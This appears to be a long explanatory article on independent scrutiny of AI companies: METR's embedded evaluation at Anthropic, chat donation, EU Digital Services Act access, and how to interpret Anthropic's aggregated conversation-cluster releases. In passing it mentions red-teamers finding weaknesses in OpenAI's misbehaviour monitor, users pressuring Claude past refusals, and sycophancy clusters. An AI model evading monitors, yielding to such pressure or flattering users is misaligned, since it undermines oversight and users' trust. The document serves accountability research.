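Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools, with roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material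 and details of model architecture.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic decides what belongs in these categories. METR can object publicly as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

The redaction rule for customer data suggests that evaluators might come across such data, but it does not establish that they may read users' conversations. METR's main report so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), used other kinds of evidence to examine how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR reviewed performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased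 models.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took METR about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used free tokens from the company. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

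Readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind this estimate. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report, not only the categories it described in October. METR says the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did not want other AI developers to benefit from confidential information.

METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing. A safety study of conversations could do the same by stating how many cases the evaluators read and which ones the company would not let them describe.

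Shorter visits can also be useful. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring misbehaviour and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done similar work at Anthropic earlier in 2026. Researchers could test a grader in a similar way by reading a sample of its decisions on company premises and publishing only its error rates.

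People disagree about whether evaluators can remain independent under these conditions. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that they cannot, because METR is too small, too close to Anthropic socially, and would have to leave if the company withdrew its permission. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that a financial auditor who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have a conflict of interest.

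Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Testing a finished model shortly before release can miss dangers that arise while the company is developing it or using it internally. It also reveals little about whether the company's monitors cover everywhere the model runs. Apollo Research has a stake in the outcome because it has been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator.

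Outsiders may need to work inside a company to see its most important evidence, but they have little power if the company can end their access. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But those examiners have legal authority, while METR depends on Anthropic's consent. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

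### Joint papers, donated chats and legal rights

Before the pilot, outsiders who wanted to use private traffic usually had to collaborate with company staff. For example, the OpenAI and MIT Media Lab study of emotional use combined ChatGPT records with a month-long experiment, which would not have been possible with an aggregate release or a public dataset. But the company controls the data in such a collaboration, and its employees share responsibility for the conclusions. If the two sides disagree about an awkward result, the outside researchers may have no way to continue without the company.

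Chat donation avoids this dependence. Users can export their own conversations from services such as ChatGPT and Claude and pass them to researchers, or share them through a tool such as the ShareLM plugin. European data protection law gives people a right to a copy of their personal data. The Rutgers project shows that donation can work on a large scale.

Researchers with donated chats can read what people wrote and change their research questions as often as they like. But volunteers may differ from other users, and those who can choose which chats to donate will probably leave out embarrassing ones. Donated text is also unlikely to include the results of the company's safety classifiers or the model's full reasoning. Donors can consent only for themselves, so researchers still have to protect other people mentioned in the chats, such as a donor's business partner.

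A legal right of access would reduce the company's power to choose who studies it. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines, which the European Commission designates based on their having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern what the law calls systemic risks, such as harm to public health or elections, or what the company does to reduce them.

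A national regulator approves the researchers and sends their data request to the company. The company can ask for changes if it does not have the data or if sharing them would create serious security or confidentiality problems, but the regulator decides. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, able to keep the data secure, and willing to publish their results free of charge.

The EU's Digital Services Act does not cover a chatbot just because many people use it. The Act defines an online platform as a service that spreads its users' content to the public, which a private chat does not do. A chatbot that searches the web might count as a search engine, and the European Commission could then designate it if it had enough users. Even then, the company could dispute whether researchers' right to data extends to chats in which the model never ran a search, such as a long conversation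 about suicide.

| Route | What researchers see | Who chooses the question | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot | Cluster descriptions and counts | The researchers, with technical help from Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Joint paper | Depends on the project | Company staff and outside authors | The company |
| Work inside the company | Internal tools, documents and staff, but not necessarily users' chats | The evaluators, within the agreed purpose | The company |
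| Chat donation | Text that users choose to share | The researchers | Each user |
| Article 40 | Data named in an approved request | The researchers, if the question concerns a systemic risk | The regulator, after hearing any objection from the company |

Donation is currently the most practical choice for researchers who need to read conversations without a company's permission. Studying a rare fault takes far more conversations, so it would probably require a company's traffic. Researchers could combine the two by developing a grader on donated chats and asking the company to run it on a random sample, with a small part of that sample set aside for checking.

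### Whether companies publish only what suits them

According to Guo, AI researchers complain that companies release only the data they want the public to see. Shayne Longpre, who co-leads the AI Observatory, told Guo that "no single company report tells the whole story". A company could mislead readers without publishing anything false, for example by measuring 20 faults and reporting only the 12 that had become rarer.

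Anthropic accepts the criticism in part, acknowledging that a few companies hold most of the data on real use and often publish analyses that address their own questions rather than outsiders'. It presents the pilot as a way to let outsiders choose the questions. Under Anthropic's privacy rules, an unflattering finding also does not count as a privacy harm. If a cluster showed that many people ask Claude how to cheat on their partners, the company could not use those rules to hide it merely because it looked bad.

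In its October announcement, Anthropic argued that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. These are good reasons to withhold a working jailbreak or the details of how the company trains its models, but much weaker reasons to withhold how often a released model gives users false information.

The pilot is some evidence against the strongest version of the complaint. Anthropic gave up control over the conclusions, told its partners what it had removed, and released the data they received. But it selected the partners, and a company can avoid unwelcome findings by not inviting the people most likely to look for them. To judge whether a company was doing this, the public would need to see which proposals it rejected and why.

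An open programme could reduce the problem. A company could publish its selection criteria, have outsiders choose among the proposals, and register each study's questions before running it. It could also promise to release the main results whatever they were. After the pilot, Anthropic invited other researchers to express interest, but it was still working out what kinds of studies it could support and how many it could run at once.

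## How to read an aggregate release and what it leaves out

Most people who use a company's conversation data have to judge the data without seeing the conversations. The data Anthropic published from its pilot in August 2026 are good practice for this because anyone can download them. According to Captain Compliance, they contain 2,077 rows and total about 5.6 megabytes. The three studies covered about 750,000 conversations, so the release has room for fewer than eight characters per conversation.

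Each row in Stanford's part describes one cluster of conversations. One is titled "Escalates pressure to bypass refusals" and, according to its description, users invoked urgency, emotional stakes or authority to get past Claude's resistance. The row also lists the number of conversations in the cluster and their breakdown by the study's other facets. The checks below apply to rows like this one and to any percentages calculated from them.

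### Check which traffic is missing

Reading an aggregate release starts with establishing whose conversations could have entered the sample. None of the pilot's data came from business or API customers, and the same is true of the results that Tamkin and colleagues published in 2024. Other exclusions vary by study. The table compares the pilot with the ChatGPT data that Williams and colleagues used to test OpenAI's forecasts.

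| Traffic | Stanford and Oxford (Claude chats) | METR (Claude Code) | OpenAI's forecasts (ChatGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and API customers, including those with zero retention | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Users who opted out of model improvement | No exclusion reported | Left out | Left out |
| Temporary or incognito chats | No exclusion reported | No exclusion reported | Left out |
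| Conversations with attached files | Stanford's sample includes some | No exclusion reported | Left out |
| The company's coding agent | Left out of Stanford's sample | The subject of the study | Left out |
| The company's own employees | No exclusion reported | No exclusion reported | Left out |

Some kinds of data may be missing from a sample even if the release mentions no exclusion. Stanford's sample must contain some conversations with attachments, because one cluster describes users who uploaded screenshots or files after Claude could not open a link. It is less clear whether the model that labelled those conversations could see the files.

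Excluding traffic from a study can make the published misbehaviour rate differ from the overall rate. If a study covers a share *w* of all traffic and finds a rate of *r*₁ there, and the rate in the missing traffic is *r*₂, the overall rate is *w* × *r*₁ + (1 − *w*) × *r*₂. For example, if a study covers half the traffic and finds a rate of 0.1%, but the rate in the other half is 0.4%, the overall rate is 0.25%, two and a half times the published figure. A reader who knows nothing about the missing half can conclude only that the overall rate is between 0.05% and 50.05%.

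The missing traffic is probably also different in kind. Much API traffic comes from software, with nobody reading each reply. Stanford's finding that people direct most of the work therefore applies to people typing in a chat window, and Shao and colleagues warn against extending it to agents. People may opt out of model improvement because their work is confidential. If so, METR's sample would contain too few commercial projects.

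A release also leaves out conversations outside its date range. Stanford's conversations run from 25 April to 9 May 2026, so they can't show a fault introduced by a model released in June. According to Captain Compliance, METR also has a separate follow-up sample for an addendum, so it helps to check which sample a METR figure came from.

### Why unretained traffic matters for misuse

Zero retention creates a more serious gap than an exclusion, because not even the developer can go back and look at the conversations. Suppose a thief steals a bank analyst's login and has Claude summarise customer files. Each request looks like the analyst's normal work. The theft would show up as a change in behaviour, such as ten times the usual number of requests, all sent at night. Without stored records, a monitor has no earlier activity to compare this with.

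Anthropic gave stolen logins as one reason for its 30-day retention rule. The rule changed nothing for consumer plans, whose conversations Anthropic already kept, but it applied to zero-retention customers, including those who bought Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

Anthropic announced the compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in September. It restores the stored history but lets the customer keep the logs and encryption keys and judge each warning. The automated systems look for signs of stolen logins and of attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons.

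This should catch some attacks that a request-by-request filter would miss, but it does little for readers of aggregate releases. If the customer's staff investigate a warning and don't share the result, Anthropic may never learn whether the misuse was real, and Anthropic has announced no plan to publish counts. A statement that misuse of Claude is rare is therefore weak evidence about misuse through business accounts if it is based on consumer chats. Business customers also have access to the programming tools that suit large automated attacks.

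### Check how rare a problem the data can show

Even within the traffic a study covers, a random sample can miss a rare failure altogether. If a failure occurs in a fraction *p* of conversations, a random sample of *n* conversations will miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| How often the failure occurs | Chance of at least one case in 250,000 conversations | In 1 million | In 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
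| 1 in 100,000 | 92% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 22% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 2.5% | 9.5% | 63% |

Each study in the pilot had about 250,000 conversations, so it had a 2.5% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A study would need about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance. Williams and colleagues use a catastrophic failure this rare as their example of what OpenAI's simulations would probably miss. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten such failures a day.

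A case in the sample may still not appear in the release, because Clio drops clusters below the aggregation threshold. Anthropic has not published the threshold for the pilot. If it were 50 conversations, a pattern in a sample of 250,000 would have to occur in at least 1 in 5,000 conversations (0.02%) to appear as its own cluster.

Because the number of cases in a sample varies by chance, a pattern with a true rate of exactly 0.02% would reach 50 cases only about half the time. For a 95% chance of reaching 50, it would need a rate of about 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000. These figures assume that Clio puts every case in the same cluster. If it split them between two, both clusters might fall below 50 and be left out.

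The threshold hides far more than sampling does. If a failure occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations, a sample of 250,000 will almost certainly include it, with about 25 cases on average. But the chance of reaching the 50 cases it needs for its own cluster is negligible. Anthropic might merge the cases into a broader cluster, where they would be counted under a title that does not mention them.

Thresholds affect comparisons between groups even more, because Anthropic also suppresses combinations of categories that fall below the minimum. Only 19 countries have at least 2,000 conversations in Stanford's data. In a country with exactly 2,000, a minimum of 50 would hide any pattern in fewer than 2.5% of its conversations.

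The absence of a cluster is therefore poor evidence that something does not happen. Developers can report much rarer faults if they already know about them and count them with a fixed grader, which does not rely on clusters. For example, OpenAI published rates below 1 in 100,000 for some kinds of disallowed content.

### Check what happened out of view

A safety researcher looking at the cluster of users who pressed Claude to drop a refusal would want to know whether the refusal was justified and whether Claude gave in. The cluster's title and description don't cover either point, because the cluster was based only on the question of how users respond to difficulties.

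In another facet, Stanford had a model judge whether friction was productive, which the prompt defines as leading to clarification, better understanding or "improved output". If a user pressured Claude into giving dangerous instructions, the model could have decided that the user made progress and labelled the friction productive. Finding out how often that happened would require reading the conversations.

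The release also leaves out what happens after each conversation ends. Shao and colleagues found that users restarted after only 0.8% of difficulties, but this counts only restarts within the same chat, so it misses anyone who gave up and opened a new window. Users appeared to take Claude's output without changes in about 13% of high-stakes conversations. The researchers point out that people may edit the text later, so the true share is probably lower. But editing doesn't guarantee care, since someone who spends an hour reworking a contract with Claude may then send it without having a lawyer read it.

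An Anthropic study of people's skill with AI used a framework of 24 behaviours, and The Decoder reports that only 11 of them show up directly in chats. One of the other 13 is telling people that a model wrote something before sharing it with them. Users may also check a model's work outside the chat, so a low rate of visible checking in a set of transcripts doesn't show that they fail to check.

An aggregate release also leaves out each person's history. Suppose a million conversations in a year show someone relying on Claude for a decision they should make themselves. They could come from a million people who did this once, or from 50,000 people who did it 20 times each. The second case is more worrying for those involved, but a small random sample would look nearly the same in both, because it would seldom include two conversations from one person. Each study in the pilot also drew its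 own sample, so nobody can follow users from one study to another. Anthropic says it would have to reconsider the privacy risks if it supported research that followed people over time.

Finally, Anthropic's staff altered or withheld clusters that described how users got around Claude's safeguards, though Anthropic reports that it shared the vast majority of descriptions of misuse. The Stanford paper instead reports that Anthropic removed some conversations, fewer than 5%, for breaking its usage policies, which would lead a reader to conclude that the statistics exclude misuse.

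The numbers fit Anthropic's account better. Removing 4.28% of a 250,000-conversation sample would leave about 239,000, but Stanford's totals cover 249,834. The study also attributes 0.6% of difficulties to users with hostile intentions. Unless the original sample was larger than reported, Anthropic seems to have hidden descriptions while leaving most of the conversations in the totals. The release can therefore give a rough idea of what people tried to misuse Claude for, but not of which methods worked.

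### Check whether the cluster name exaggerates

Because Clio's prompts favour names that describe harm clearly, a cluster's name can sound worse than its typical conversation. According to Anthropic, ordinary legal guidance may be named "uncredentialed legal advice", agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy", and a correct answer without caveats "overconfidence". A reader can test such a name by replacing it with the mildest behaviour it could describe. For example, a row named "uncritical sycophancy" is not evidence of sycophancy if the rest of the row is consistent with Claude having merely agreed with the user.

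Labels written by researchers can have the same effect. Stanford's study classified 81.5% of users as "blunt", which sounds rude. The definition covers requests with no softening language and no acknowledgement of Claude's replies, so "convert this table to metric" would qualify. The next category, "neutral", also covers messages without polite phrases, so the same request could reasonably have gone there. The figure mostly shows that people type to Claude much as they would into a search engine.

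Even an accurate cluster name does not fit every conversation in the cluster. At the 3% error rate from the 2024 tests, an average cluster of Stanford's high-stakes tasks would contain about ten misplaced conversations. That rate applies only to sorting by topic, so a cluster about Claude's behaviour or a user's feelings could have many more errors.

### Check what the cluster sizes mean

Anthropic estimates that 10% of conversations span several topics, which would be about 25,000 in Stanford's sample, but Clio counts each under only one. Suppose 4% of conversations are mainly about health, and another 1% start with something else and then turn to health. The clusters might then show health at 4%, and a fifth of the conversations in which Claude discussed health would count towards other subjects.

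Boundaries between clusters also change from one run to the next. Claude may describe similar conversations in different words, which can split one topic among several clusters, while a small topic may share a cluster with unrelated ones. For example, one run might put 600 conversations about disputes between flatmates in a single cluster, and the next might put 350 of them in a cluster about flatmates and 250 in one about rent. Someone comparing the two flatmate clusters would report a fall of 42%, although the conversations are identical.

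Anthropic recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is. They are better whenever a reader will compare two numbers, whether between models, countries or months. The researcher has to use the same wording and labelling model for both numbers.

The Stanford study contains both kinds of figure, and they are not equally reliable. The study found friction in 49.7% of conversations using a yes-or-no question, so that figure does not depend on Clio's clustering. The causes come from an open-ended question, whose answers Clio sorted into 81 clusters. The widely repeated figure of 8.3% for hallucination therefore depends on cluster sizes. An answer such as "the assistant gave wrong details" might count as hallucination in one run and as a model limitation in another. The order of magnitude may well be right, but a change from 8.3% to 7% in a later study would mean very little.

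To measure this more reliably, the researchers could first use the clusters from one sample to list the causes, including any that nobody had thought of, and add the options "several" and "cannot tell". They could then count the causes by having a model choose from that list for every conversation in a fresh sample.

Fixed categories can mislead because readers see the label, while the model classifies by the definition. Stanford's finding that humans led 72% of collaborations comes from a category named "human leads, AI assists", which the prompt defines as "AI agent requires human input to successfully complete the task". Claude might design an entire budget and need only the user's income figures. That would fit the definition even though the user led nothing. The prompts are public, so readers can check the definitions before repeating a figure.

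### Four questions to ask about any percentage

Shao and colleagues report that Claude actively taught the user something in 67% of conversations. The figure is a useful exercise because it sounds simple and the release contains enough information to analyze it in detail.

1. **Of what traffic?** The 67% refers to 175,000 conversations in which a model judged that the user was trying to learn something. Claude taught in 117,544 of them, which is 47% of the whole sample. The sample itself covers 15 days of consumer chats and no business use.
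2. **Labelled by whom?** A Claude model read each conversation and chose the main teaching method from a list. The question took for granted that Claude was teaching, although "not applicable" was among the answers. A model from the same family as the one it judges may also be generous about what counts as teaching.
3. **Checked how?** The researchers checked the question only on the ten WildChat conversations they had used to tune it, and could not check the labels on Claude traffic. For its 2025 study of emotional conversations, Anthropic revised its definitions on WildChat until people and Claude agreed more than 80% of the time, and it later tested them on real Claude chats. Even that standard allows nearly one label in five to be in dispute. It may be good enough for a behaviour found in half of all conversations, but it is useless for a fault found in one in a thousand.
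4. **Chosen for publication by whom?** Stanford's researchers decided to report this number, and Anthropic could not block it for being unflattering. Because the counts are public, anyone who prefers 47% can calculate it. When a company chooses both the question and the result to publish, readers should ask for a list of everything it measured, including the results it left out.
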